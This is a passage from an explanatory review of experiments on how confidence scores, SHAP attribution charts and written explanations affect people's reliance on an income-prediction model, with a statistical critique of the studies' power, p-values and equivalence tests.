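| Ideal | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 14 |
| Indiscriminate | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Trusting | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 12 |
| Cautious | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 25% | 11 |

The indiscriminate person relies on the model as much as the ideal person does but gets four fewer answers right, all because of discrimination loss. The trusting person loses two correct answers by relying on the model too much, and the cautious person loses three by relying on it too little.

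If a new display turned the indiscriminate person into the trusting one, reliance would double without better matching the model's confidence. Accuracy would still rise from 10 to 12, because the model is right in most of these disagreements. If the display instead turned the indiscriminate person into the ideal one, the switch percentage would stay at 50% and accuracy would rise to 14. Either change could be called improved trust, but only the second is trust calibration.

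The IBM experiment tested how much people relied on the model (F = 4.64) and how well their reliance followed its confidence (F = 15.8). The two results are connected because the extra switching, which was concentrated above 80% confidence, also raised the average across all five bands.

The size of the overall rise in switching depends on which profiles the researchers chose. Suppose that seeing the score raises switching by 20 points in the top two confidence bands and has no effect in the other three. If each band contains the same number of disagreements, the overall switch percentage rises by 8 points. If three-quarters of the disagreements are in the top two bands, it rises by 15 points, and if none are, it doesn't rise. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how much more people would rely on a model in ordinary use, whereas the pattern across bands doesn't depend in this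 way on how many disagreements fall in each band.

Behzad and colleagues also found both effects in 2025. Showing confidence raised the odds of compliance by 35%. It increased compliance with wrong predictions when confidence was high and reduced it when confidence was low.

### The part played by even sampling and calibrated scores

Zhang and colleagues took eight profiles from each confidence band, which gave them enough low-confidence cases to compare with the high-confidence ones. A random sample of 40 profiles would have included only a few with low confidence.

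The table shows what participants who saw the confidence score could read in each band. The last column gives the number of correct predictions expected from a calibrated model if the profiles' scores average the midpoint of the band.

| Confidence band | Displayed as correct | Expected correct out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 5 or 6 times out of 10 | 4.4 |
| 60–70% | 6 or 7 times out of 10 | 5.2 |
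| 70–80% | 7 or 8 times out of 10 | 6.0 |
| 80–90% | 8 or 9 times out of 10 | 6.8 |
| 90–100% | 9 or 10 times out of 10 | 7.6 |

Sampling evenly across confidence levels probably also made the score more noticeable, because participants saw it vary across its whole range within a single session. In ordinary use, most scores would be high, and people might stop looking at them. The experiment doesn't test this, but it is a reason to expect a weaker link between confidence and switching outside the laboratory.

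The feedback let participants check the scores. Over 40 trials, they would usually see that predictions with high scores were right more often. But each band had only eight profiles, so about one participant in five would, by chance, see the model get at least six right in the lowest band, where the expected number is 4.4. Participants may have followed the scores because they believed the wording, because the feedback confirmed it, or both, and the design can't separate these explanations. In many real decisions, the right answer arrives months later or never, so users would have to rely on the wording alone.

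The researchers needed the calibration check to treat switching at high confidence as a sign of trust calibration. Participants could have followed badly wrong scores just as closely, which would have produced the same F statistic of 15.8.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that when an AI system's confidence scores understated how likely it was to be right, people disregarded its advice more often and gained less accuracy from it.

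However, calibration may not be what makes people respond to a score. Nizri and colleagues compared calibrated and uncalibrated models in two tasks, rain forecasting and loan approval. The correlation between people's decisions and the predictions rose significantly only when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated probabilities for how people perceive them. People tend to treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher, so the adjustment made the displayed numbers more extreme. For example, if people react to a reported 90% as though it were 80%, the display would show 90% when the true chance is 80%. The adjusted numbers were therefore no longer calibrated if taken literally.

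The IBM experiment had no group with uncalibrated scores, so it can't show whether calibration made participants more willing to follow the model. Its participants also read the score as a number of times out of 10, while Nizri and colleagues asked people to act on a probability of rain or repayment, and this difference may have affected responses.

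## Whether attributions alone help people judge a prediction

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with SHAP bars. People who saw the bars switched to the model's answer about as often as people who saw only its prediction, and their final answers were no more accurate. But only nine people saw the bars, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A larger census experiment published in 2021 also found no significant benefit from explanations, although its explanations were rules rather than attributions.

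### Nine people with SHAP bars

To test whether feature attributions would help people spot doubtful predictions, the researchers recruited nine new workers through Mechanical Turk and gave them the task from Experiment 1, with a bar chart of attributions in place of the confidence score. All nine worked with the model that used marital status and saw its prediction. Hiding it would have been pointless because participants could have read it off the chart. The model predicted "above" if the orange bars were longer in total than the blue ones.

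For comparison, Zhang and colleagues reused two groups of nine people from Experiment 1 who had worked with the same model. One group had seen only the model's predictions, and the other had seen both the predictions and the confidence scores.

| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch percentage | All three groups | F(2,24) = 4.17, p = .028 |
| Switch percentage | Whether the group differences depend on the model's confidence | F(8,96) = 3.81, p < .001 |
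| Switch percentage | Score against prediction alone | p = .011 |
| Switch percentage | Score against SHAP bars | p < .001 |
| Switch percentage | SHAP bars against prediction alone | p = .66 |
| Agreement percentage | All three groups | F(2,24) = 0.637, p = .537 |
| Accuracy of final answers | All three groups | F(2,24) = 0.810, p = .457 |

People who saw the confidence score switched to the model's prediction more often when the model was more confident. Those who saw the SHAP attribution bars or the prediction alone switched at a roughly constant rate regardless of its confidence. Final accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower with the bars. The bars didn't significantly change agreement with the model, but neither did the confidence score in these small groups, so the result isn't evidence against SHAP in particular.

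Of the 27 people in the two significant F tests, 18 were already in Experiment 1, so these tests add no new evidence about the confidence score. Only the comparison between the bars and the prediction alone is new, and its p-value of .66 concerns only how often people switched on average. If the bars had made people switch 20 percentage points more often on confident predictions and 20 points less often on doubtful ones, that would have been excellent trust calibration, but the average could have stayed the same, and the test would then have shown no effect.

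To detect calibration, the researchers would have to test whether the attribution bars changed how the switch percentage varied across confidence bands, compared with the prediction alone. They report such a test only for all three groups together, and the score group alone could have produced the significant result. For the bars, they relied on a graph in which the switch percentage looked flat.

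### How few decisions there were

The graph shows a switch percentage for each group in each of the five confidence bands. Those percentages come from very few decisions, because people can switch only when they disagree with the model. If a participant is right on 65% of profiles and the model on 75%, and their errors are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

0.65 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.425

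That is 17 disagreements in 40 trials, or between three and four in each band, so a group of nine makes about 30 decisions per band.

Zhang and colleagues note that disagreements were rare when the model was confident. If people were right on 80% of the profiles in the top confidence band, where the model was right on about 95%, each person would have disagreed with it fewer than two times in eight, or about 17 times across all nine people. The actual number would have been lower, because people and the model tended to find the same profiles hard.

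If each of two groups has 30 decisions and a switch percentage near 50%, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. With 17 decisions per group, the margin is about 34 points. These margins are too small because they treat every decision as independent, when some people are more willing to switch than others. Five such data points could form a flat line even if there were a fair amount of real calibration.

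However, nine people were enough to reveal the effect of the score. If the bars had affected switching as strongly, the graph would probably have shown it. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that SHAP bars don't calibrate reliance as well as a printed score, at least for crowdworkers with little training in reading them, but much weaker evidence that the bars have no effect.

The comparison is also weak because the researchers recruited the SHAP group separately, after analysing Experiment 1. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, advise researchers to sample the groups they want to compare at the same time and to assign people to them at random. Workers who sign up in different weeks may differ in experience, patience or willingness to take advice. The p-values assume random assignment, which spreads such differences across the groups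 by chance.

People's unaided accuracy was 65% in Experiment 1 and 63% in Experiment 2, so the new workers were probably about as good at the task. But equally accurate people can still differ a lot in how readily they give up their own answer.

### A p-value that is too small

Zhang and colleagues report a p-value below .001 for the confidence score against the SHAP bars, which can't be right if the test counted each person once. The overall test on the same 27 people gives F = 4.17 and p = .028, and that F limits how small the p-value for any one pair can be. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this. The calculation below is not theirs but uses only their published figures.

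Let D be the gap between the highest and lowest of the three group averages, and s² the variance among people in the same group. For a given D, the overall F is smallest when the third average lies exactly halfway between the other two. With nine people per group, this means:

F ≥ 9 × D² / (4 × s²)

The researchers compared pairs of groups with Tukey's test, which adjusts for making three comparisons. Its statistic is q = D / √(s² / 9), where D is the difference between two group means and s² is the variance within groups. With three equal groups, q² can be at most 4F. Since F is 4.17, q can be at most 4.08, which for 27 people gives a p-value of about .02. A p-value below .001 would require a q of nearly 6 and an overall F of more than 8, about twice the published value. Even without Tukey's adjustment, the p-value could not be lower than about .008.

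The most likely explanation is that the pairwise test used several observations per person. Each participant had five switch percentages, one per confidence band, so a program could have treated the data as 135 independent values instead of 27 people. A misprint is also possible. Makin and Orban de Xivry include treating repeated measurements as independent among the ten mistakes they describe, and call it "inflating the units of analysis". In their example, researchers measure ten people twice and count 20 observations, which lowers the correlation needed for significance from 0.63 to 0.44 even though the number of people is the same.

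The published p-values also indicate how the three averages were spaced. The SHAP group had the lowest, the prediction-only group was a little under a quarter of the way up from there, and the score group had the highest. Combining this spacing with the overall F gives approximate p-values for a test that counts each person once:

| Comparison of switch percentages | Published p | Approximate p with one value per person |
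|---|---|---|
| Score against SHAP bars | < .001 | .03 |
| Score against prediction alone | .011 | .1 |
| SHAP bars against prediction alone | .66 | .8 |

The conclusion about SHAP doesn't change, since its difference from the prediction alone was never significant. But the confidence score no longer has a significant advantage over the prediction alone in these small groups. Experiment 1 is still better evidence on that point because it had 36 people on each side of that comparison. The two F tests on switching in Experiment 2 are also unaffected, since their degrees of freedom are correct for 27 people.

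### No evidence of an effect and evidence of no effect

A p-value of .66 means only that the data would not be surprising if the bars made no difference. The data might be just as unsurprising if the bars had a real effect, especially in a small sample, so the result doesn't support the idea that they have none. According to Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, around half of scientific papers wrongly report non-significant results as showing no effect.

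Zhang and colleagues accurately report "no evidence" that the bars calibrated trust better than the baseline. But they also say that their hypothesis "was rejected", which is too strong, because failing to confirm a hypothesis in a small experiment doesn't refute it.

Using the spacing above, people who saw the bars switched less often than people who saw the prediction alone, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of roughly 1.3 standard deviations to an increase of 0.7. The result is therefore compatible with the bars raising switching by about half a standard deviation, as the confidence score did in Experiment 1, or lowering it by twice that amount.

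Researchers need a different test to show that an effect is absent or too small to matter. Halsey describes the equivalence test, in which researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter. They then test separately in each direction whether the true difference is below that limit. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, they can conclude that any real difference is too small to matter. In practice, they can check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits.

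Experiment 2 was far too small to establish that SHAP bars have no effect. Suppose that a change of 10 points in the switch percentage is the smallest that would matter, and that people in the same group typically differ by 20 points. With nine people in each group, the 90% interval extends about 16 points either side of the observed difference. Even if the two groups had the same average, the interval would extend past 10 points in both directions and the result would be inconclusive. The researchers would need nearly 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when there is truly no difference.

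Zhang and colleagues also discuss Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, which found that explanations improved people's decisions. The model in that experiment was far better than the participants, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the explanations made people more willing to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. The two experiments had different results on whether explanations increase reliance, but neither found that explanations helped people judge when to rely on the model.

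### A larger experiment with rules

Alufaisan and colleagues published a bigger test in 2021. They assigned 50 people to each of three versions of the census task: no help from a model, the model's prediction, or the prediction with an explanation. Another 150 people did the same with records from COMPAS, a system for scoring criminal defendants, guessing whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Each participant judged 50 profiles drawn at random for them and learned the right answer after each one. The researchers balanced the census records so that half the people earned above the threshold, so guessing would be right half the time. The model was right on about 84% of the census profiles that participants saw.

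The explanations were anchors, which are if-then rules. Alufaisan and colleagues chose them because earlier work had found that people could use such rules accurately. A rule doesn't show evidence for and against a prediction, as the bars in an attribution chart can, so this experiment can't test whether people notice a model's uncertainty in such a chart. It also can't compare explanations with confidence scores, because no group saw the model's scores and participants only rated their confidence in their own answers.

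On the census task, people who saw the prediction were more accurate than people without it (p < .01), and so were people who saw the prediction and a rule (p < .001). These two groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = .28). On the COMPAS task, no two of the three groups differed significantly.

Alufaisan and colleagues observe that without the prediction-only group, they might have credited the explanations with a gain that people could get from the prediction alone. A study without such a group could also blame explanations for errors that the prediction alone would cause. In 2023, Chen and colleagues had 13 people do the census task first unaided and then with predictions and LIME bars. Their accuracy was 61.1% unaided and 60.6% with help. With help, they did better on profiles the model got right and worse on those it got wrong, though neither change quite reached significance.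 This pattern looks like overreliance, but the experiment had no prediction-only condition, so we can't tell whether the bars caused it or people would have followed the predictions just as readily without them.

The 2021 result, with 50 people per group, is much more informative than Experiment 2, but it is still not evidence that the rules had no effect. The rule group must have had a higher average than the prediction-only group, because its advantage over the unaided group was more clearly significant. Judging from the p-value and the typical spread of scores, the gap was probably three or four percentage points, or about two extra correct answers in 50. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. But if the rules really helped that much, an experiment with groups of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in five.

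Alufaisan and colleagues say that the null result "was not due to lack of statistical power". They had planned for a better than 80% chance of detecting a medium effect in the design as a whole, conventionally half a standard deviation, or around five points here. But a direct comparison of two groups of 50, with Tukey's correction, would detect a difference of that size only about half the time. Their claim is reasonable for large effects of explanations, but not for the modest ones that seem more likely.

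### Following right and wrong predictions

The 2021 experiment also tested more directly whether explanations help people overrule a model when it is wrong. Alufaisan and colleagues compared how often people's answers matched the model's correct predictions and its wrong ones. People followed the correct predictions more often, F(1,196) = 36.15, p < .001, and the difference was larger on the census task than on COMPAS. So people could to some extent tell correct predictions from wrong ones without a confidence score. Some of this difference would appear even if they ignored the model, because a person who is right more often than not will agree more often with correct predictions than with wrong ones.

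Explanations did not significantly change this pattern, and they did not significantly change how often people followed the model overall (p = .62). This analysis combines the two tasks, with 100 people who saw explanations and 100 who did not. A typical census participant saw about eight wrong predictions, so each census group had roughly 400 chances to follow a wrong prediction, many more than in any confidence band of the IBM experiment. The result is fairly good evidence that explanations don't greatly help people catch the model's errors. However, the researchers didn't report a separate test for the census task, so the analysis could have missed an effect limited to that task.

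The evidence on whether people paid attention to the rules is mixed. They did not take significantly longer to answer when a rule was present. But when Alufaisan and colleagues asked participants to describe their strategies, 34 of the 100 people who saw rules mentioned using the AI, compared with 21 of the 100 who saw only predictions. In both groups, the most common strategy was to rely mainly on the data in the profile.

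That strategy lowered the census participants' accuracy. Only one of the 100 who saw predictions was right more often than the model, and that person had seen the rules. On COMPAS, where the model was right only 69% of the time, ten people who saw the prediction alone beat it, as did three who saw the rules. These numbers are too small to show that the rules did harm, but they don't suggest that the rules helped people correct the model's mistakes.

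### Written explanations in 2026

Marusich and colleagues, a team that includes three of the researchers from the 2021 experiment, studied the same question using explanations written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model. GPT-4o also made the predictions, so its explanations were arguments for its own answers, not measurements of how much each attribute contributed. The team recruited 320 people, half for the census task and half for a task about whether school students would pass a class. In each task, a quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

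Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays (p = .44), which matches the 2021 result for rules. Reliance differed (p = .03), and people followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people also followed wrong predictions more often when they saw explanations, and that this increase was at least as large as the increase for correct predictions.

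The extra reliance was therefore not better calibrated, and it may have included more overreliance. Fluent text may persuade people in a way that a short rule or a bar chart doesn't, so this result is not direct evidence about SHAP. But it shows that the effect of explanations on reliance can depend on their form, so we can't assume that a null result for anchors also holds for attributions.

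## Adding attributions to a confidence score

Because a system can show both displays, designers mainly need to know whether attributions add anything to a confidence score. The score already shows the model's confidence, but SHAP bars could still reveal a bad reason behind a confident prediction, or a good one that the reader had missed. Weerts and colleagues tested this on the census task in 2019, as did Papantonis and Belle in a July 2025 article. SHAP did not measurably improve people's accuracy in either experiment, but in the later one it greatly improved their understanding of how the model worked.

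### Students checking positive predictions

Weerts and colleagues were interested in fraud detection and medical diagnosis, where software raises an alert and a specialist decides whether it is genuine. In their first experiment, an alert was a prediction that someone in the *Adult* dataset earned more than $50,000. The 102 participants, undergraduates on an introductory machine-learning course, decided whether each prediction was right. They always saw the person's five attributes, the model's confidence score and the model's average score (the base value in SHAP).

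Each student judged ten profiles twice, first without a SHAP chart and then with one added. They were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it. The profiles were the same both times, so differences in difficulty can't explain the change. It might be due to seeing each profile a second time, since no group saw the profiles twice without the chart.

The researchers compared the two rounds with McNemar's test, which counts only the answers that changed between right and wrong. They had 978 pairs of answers and found no significant difference (p = .346). Their test statistic of 0.890 implies that about 74 answers went from wrong to right and 62 from right to wrong:

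(|74 − 62| − 1)² / (74 + 62) = 0.890

The net gain is 12 answers in 978, or 1.2 percentage points. The gap between 59% and 61% looks larger because of rounding. Students changed about one answer in seven when they saw the chart, and nearly half of those changes were for the worse.

### A difference of less than five points

Weerts and colleagues then ran an equivalence test to check whether any difference was too small to matter, setting the limit at five percentage points in either direction. Their figures imply a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the result) of about 1.2 points. The observed gain was 3.2 standard errors below the upper limit and 5.3 above the lower one. Both p-values were below .001, so they concluded that any difference was smaller than five points. The matching 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.2.

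This is much better evidence than a non-significant result alone. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. If the students had gained 2.5 points, the gain would have been about two standard errors above zero and two below the limit, so SHAP would have had a real effect too small to matter.

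Whether a five-point difference matters is a judgement. Lakens (2017) recommends in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers set the limits in advance, but Weerts and colleagues added the equivalence test after the main analysis and don't say why they chose five points. The data don't rule out a three-point gain, which would help a bank that checks 10,000 alerts a year get 300 more of them right.

### Repeated answers from the same people

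McNemar's test assumes that the pairs of answers are independent of each other, but each student supplied about ten pairs. The standard error is therefore too small, as it probably was in the IBM team's pairwise tests. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* (2013) describes a version of McNemar's test that allows for such clusters of answers.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If each cluster contains m answers, and r is the correlation between changes within a cluster, the standard error grows by this factor:

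√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

The students' result would still pass an equivalence test at the usual 5% level unless the correlation r were above about 0.3. A correlation that high would require the chart to consistently help some students and harm others, which seems unlikely. Weerts and colleagues used a stricter level of 0.5% because they ran several tests. At that level, the result would fail with a correlation of about 0.06.

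The answers also form clusters by profile, which is a more serious problem. All the students judged the same ten profiles, so each profile has about 98 pairs of answers. A chart might help most students on one profile and mislead most of them on another. With clusters this large, a correlation of only 0.03 within profiles would make the result statistically insignificant even at the 5% level. The experiment shows that SHAP made little difference on these ten profiles, but it is much weaker evidence about other profiles.

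In their second experiment, Weerts and colleagues improved the analysis by allowing for differences among both people and cases. The 57 participants, mostly graduate students in computing, judged predictions about whether Portuguese school students would pass mathematics, based on 13 attributes. SHAP again had no significant effect on accuracy, but the 95% interval was very wide. For someone who is right 60% of the time without SHAP, the interval would include accuracies from 42% to 80% with SHAP. The experiment is too inconclusive to add much support to the equivalence result.

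### What students did with the charts

After the first experiment, the students discussed the ten profiles in small groups and wrote 22 reports. They mentioned the person's attributes most often as evidence, followed by the confidence score. They described three uses of SHAP:

- If the chart matched their intuitions, they took it as a sign that the prediction was correct.
- If it looked wrong, they adjusted the confidence score in their heads. One group noticed that a capital gain had lowered a person's estimated chance of a high income, found this counterintuitive and treated the score as too low.
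- In rare cases, the chart changed what they had first believed about the person.

People can adjust the score only when they have both displays. Doing so would improve their decisions if their intuitions on that point were better than the model's, and make them worse otherwise. The students wrote their reports afterwards, so they may have described how they thought they should have used the chart.

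In the second experiment, participants explained each decision as they made it. On one case, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP mentioned the student's absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. Weerts and colleagues found such differences in five of the 14 cases they examined. The charts drew attention to attributes that people would otherwise have ignored, but accuracy did not measurably improve.

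Students in the census experiment also reported about the same mental effort with SHAP as without it, averaging 4.81 and 4.74 on a nine-point scale. An equivalence test showed that the difference was within half a point. But the researchers had dropped two profiles from the SHAP set because those profiles took significantly less effort than the others, and the chart may have helped most on those two.

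### Four displays, each adding to the last

Papantonis and Belle randomly assigned people to one of four displays. The first showed only the model's prediction, and the second added its confidence score. The third also gave the model's recall for each income class, which is the share of people actually in that class whom the model classifies correctly. The fourth added two SHAP charts, a local one for the person in the profile and a global one showing each attribute's average influence.

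The article reports 120 participants in its abstract but 112 in its methods and conclusion. The results fit 112, which makes four groups of 28. For example, 64.3% of one group answered one question correctly, which is 18 people out of 28 but doesn't match any whole number out of 30, the group size if there had been 120 participants.

Everyone practiced on 12 profiles and then judged 16 more without feedback. The researchers chose equal numbers of profiles for each combination of difficulty for people (easy or hard) and model confidence (above 80% or below 65%). Half of the people in the profiles earned above the threshold, and the model was right on 75% of the profiles.

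The accuracy figures below come from the 2023 preprint. The numbers of switches follow from the percentages that Papantonis and Belle published.

| Display | Accuracy before help | Accuracy with help (95% interval) | Switches that corrected an answer | Switches that spoiled one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 70.5% | 77.9% (74.7–80.8) | 57 | 24 |
| With confidence score | 74.1% | 78.5% (75–82.3) | 39 | 19 |
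| With score and recall | 77.6% | 79.9% (76.3–83.4) | 37 | 27 |
| With score, recall and SHAP | 76.7% | 78.3% (75.4–81) | 24 | 17 |

Assisted accuracy was significantly above the model's 75% in every group except the one that saw only predictions. Papantonis and Belle take this as evidence that a confidence score is enough to improve performance. However, the four groups ended within two points of each other, and the prediction-only group missed significance because its interval starts at 74.7%, while the confidence group's starts at 75%. That isn't evidence that the score made people more accurate. The prediction-only group also gained the most from the model's help, although it had more room to improve.

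The last two rows give the best estimate of what SHAP added, because those groups differ only in the charts and the instructions for reading them. People who saw the charts were 1.6 points less accurate with help, and the two groups' intervals overlap almost completely. The comparison shows no benefit from SHAP, even though it may have favoured the charts. People in the SHAP group had to answer at least two of three questions about the charts correctly to take part, which may have selected more careful participants.

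No group saw the score and the SHAP charts without the recall rates. The experiment therefore can't show what SHAP adds to a confidence score alone, and any difference between the second and fourth displays could come from the recall rates, the charts or both.

Accuracy in the SHAP group fell by 5.35 points on profiles where both the person and the model were confident. Papantonis and Belle suggest that the explanations may have caused overreliance, or that participants had too much information to keep track of. But SHAP is an unlikely cause, because the preprint's appendix reports the same fall in the group given recall rates without SHAP. Each group had a net loss of six correct answers out of 112, which was just significant in the SHAP group and just short of significance in the other.

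When people were unsure and the model was confident, accuracy rose in every group, by 22 points with predictions alone and by 7 to 11 points with the other displays. The model could help most in these cases, and people followed its predictions even when they couldn't see its confidence score.

### Reported reliance and the recall rates

After each decision, participants rated how much they had relied on the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among participants shown only the confidence score, ratings were 19.44% higher when the model's confidence was high than when it was low. In the other three groups, ratings hardly changed with the model's confidence. The effect of the model's confidence on ratings differed significantly across the four groups (p = .001).

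The preprint reports the same difference as 9.87%, with an identical test statistic. That figure is probably a percentage of the seven-point scale, while the journal article's is a percentage of the lower rating. Either way, the gap is about 0.7 points.

When participants had more information, their reported reliance no longer tracked the confidence score. This happened even in the group that saw recall rates without SHAP charts, so the charts can't be the only cause, but adding them didn't restore that relationship either.

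The recall rates seem to have affected decisions. Participants read that the model had a 91% success rate for people below the threshold and a much lower one for people above it. When the participant was unsure and the model confident, those who saw these rates switched to the model's prediction in 89% of disagreements where it predicted "below" and 41% where it predicted "above". With the score alone, the figures were 60% and 57%. These percentages come from few decisions, and according to the preprint, no differences in switching were statistically significant.

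If people did respond this way, they may have misread the rates. Recall gives the share of low earners whom the model labels "below". It doesn't give the share of "below" predictions that are right, though Papantonis and Belle interpret it that way when they explain the switching. The two can be very different. Suppose that recall is 91% for low earners and 59% for high earners, which gives 75% overall when the two groups are equal in size:

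| | Model predicts "below" | Model predicts "above" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 low earners | 91 | 9 |
| 100 high earners | 41 | 59 |
| Share of these predictions that are right | 69% | 87% |

The "above" predictions are more reliable, even though the model's recall is lower for high earners. If the rates were similar on the profiles in the experiment, participants' willingness to accept predictions rose for the less reliable ones and fell for the more reliable ones.

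This also complicates a result in favour of SHAP. When people in the SHAP group switched to "above", they were right 80% of the time. Papantonis and Belle suggest that the charts helped them disregard the poor recall rate and judge each case individually, but the "above" predictions may have been accurate anyway.

### Better understanding without better error detection

SHAP had its clearest effect on a final nine-question test. For one question, participants saw a profile and had to identify the attribute that had most influenced the model's prediction. In the SHAP group, 64.3% answered correctly, compared with nobody in the other three groups.

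If those 84 people had guessed at random among the eight attributes, about ten would have been right. None was, so the correct answer must have been one that people would reject on common sense. The gap would probably be smaller on a typical profile, where the most influential attribute is easier to guess, but it is still good evidence that people had learned something from the charts that they couldn't have worked out from predictions and scores.

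The SHAP group also did better than the prediction-only group at naming the most and least influential attributes overall, saying which change to a profile would reverse a prediction, and predicting the model's output. The recall group did no better than the prediction-only group on any of these, so the gains very likely come from SHAP. The local and global charts always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

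People's sense of understanding poorly reflected this knowledge. The SHAP group reported a better understanding of the model than the groups with the score or the recall rates did, but not a significantly better one than people who had seen only predictions. Papantonis and Belle suggest that people with little information assume the model reasons as they do, and that a confidence score makes them more cautious about assuming so.

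SHAP made no significant difference on the two questions about whether a prediction was correct. A reader who knows that marital status drives a prediction still doesn't know whether a particular married person earns above the threshold. But two questions are a weak test, and the 95% interval runs from 25 percentage points worse to 21 points better, so this result, unlike the 2019 result on accuracy, doesn't rule out a useful effect.

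### Felt trust and behaviour

Papantonis and Belle also asked participants how far they trusted each prediction. They argue that trust is an attitude while reliance is a behaviour, and that researchers who measure only switching or agreement can't tell what people feel. Their ratings support this:

| | When participants were confident in their own answer | When they switched to the model's answer |
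|---|---|---|
| Reported reliance | 13.35% lower | 65.72% higher |
| Felt trust | 7.24% higher | 7.83% higher |

Confident participants trusted the model's predictions more but relied on them less. If someone is sure that a 50-year-old executive earns above the income threshold and the model predicts the same, they have good reason to trust the prediction but no need to use it. The agreement percentage would still count this trial as reliance. Participants rated their reliance below 3 out of 7 in 29% of the trials where they and the model agreed.

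Switching is closer to self-reported reliance, but it is a poor measure of trust. People rated their trust higher than their reliance on trials where they kept their first answer, but rated reliance higher when they switched. Someone who doesn't know what a part-time clerk earns may take the model's answer without trusting it much, because no other help is available.

The displays also affected felt trust and reported reliance differently. In the SHAP group, felt trust was 12.3% higher when the model was confident, while reported reliance didn't vary with the model's confidence. Whether this display appears to calibrate trust therefore depends on which rating a researcher uses.

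The ratings also have weaknesses. Participants gave them just after deciding, and someone who had just switched would find it hard to deny relying on the model, so some of the 65.72% rise comes from the question itself. People can also follow a model's advice without noticing its influence. Papantonis and Belle did not test whether the comparison between switching and keeping an answer, or the 29% figure, was statistically significant. The switch percentage is still a reasonable measure of what people do, but the IBM result on confidence scores doesn't show that participants felt more trust in the model.

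### Loans and job applicants

Later experiments on other tasks also add explanations to a confidence score. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people approved or rejected eight loan applications. One group worked without the model. Another saw the model's prediction, its confidence score and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw the same information plus an explanation, which for one group was a SHAP chart.

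People followed the model more when its score was high, but SHAP did not significantly improve their accuracy. This is not strong evidence that SHAP had no effect. In the researchers' May 2025 preprint, the estimated benefit would take someone from 60% correct to about 68%. Its p-value was .035, above the .01 threshold the researchers had set to allow for testing several hypotheses. The baseline was the group without a model, so the estimate probably measures the benefit of the whole display, not what SHAP added to the score.

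The scores in the loan experiment also differed from those in the census experiments. Cau and Spano calculated them from a measure of the model's uncertainty, and the scores ranged from 9% to 85%. A score of 9% can't be the probability of the predicted class, which is never below 50% when there are only two classes.

Participants who saw explanations ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions. When the model's confidence score was high, they ranked information about the model (its prediction, confidence and accuracy) second and the explanation third. When the score was low, they ranked the two about equally. This suggests that people use explanations more when the score alone isn't enough to decide.

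Cau and Spano (2025) also studied decisions about job candidates, and *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes that experiment, in which participants could request explanations. Their research group, CG3HCI, reported in its announcement, *Paper Accepted at IUI 2025* (2025), that accuracy and overreliance did not differ significantly among four types of explanation.

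In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined data from both experiments to compare 242 people who had seen either local explanations, such as SHAP charts, or more general ones, such as rules. Everyone had also seen a confidence score. When the model was right, people with local explanations had 46% higher odds of answering correctly (p = .030). But answering correctly in those cases means following the model, so a display that only made people more compliant would produce the same result.

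A better test is what people do when the model is wrong. Cau and Spano looked at wrong predictions with low confidence scores. They used a six-item questionnaire to measure participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split them at the median. Among those with a low need for cognition, 28% copied the wrong answer with a general explanation and 11% with a local one. Among those with a high need for cognition, 17% copied it with a general explanation and 24% with a local one. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may engage more deeply with the chart and persuade themselves to accept the model's reasons.

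That reversal rests on only 133 decisions and a p-value of .041. The coefficients Cau and Spano report for hiring imply much higher rates of copying, with a fall from 81% to 62% in one group and a rise from 67% to 80% in the other. The direction of the effects is therefore more certain than their size. In the loan experiment, only one of the eight applications combined a wrong prediction with low confidence, so all the loan decisions in this analysis concern the same applicant. The original loan study also found no difference in accuracy between people with high and low need for cognition (p = .78).

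Even if the reversal is real, it doesn't show what SHAP adds to a confidence score, because the analysis left out people who saw the score without an explanation. The local charts may have led people with a high need for cognition to copy more errors, or the general explanations may have helped them avoid copying errors.

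## How people read attribution bars

Papantonis and Belle's participants learned from SHAP charts which attributes drove the model's predictions, but they did not become measurably better at judging whether a prediction was right. To use an attribution to catch an error, a reader has to understand how the model weighted the attributes in that case, know how they should be weighted, and notice the difference. The chart directly helps only with the first of these.

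Suppose a model predicts "above" for a married clerk who works 15 hours a week, and the longest bar is for marital status. The bar shows that marriage counted for a lot. To reject the prediction, though, the reader must know that marriage is weak evidence of high pay for someone who works so few hours, and must remember this even though a bar that long would be reasonable for most people in the census. Readers can also wrongly reject a correct prediction because of a flaw that doesn't affect it, such as slightly too much weight on age when the other attributes settle the case.

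### The model's boundary and the task's boundary

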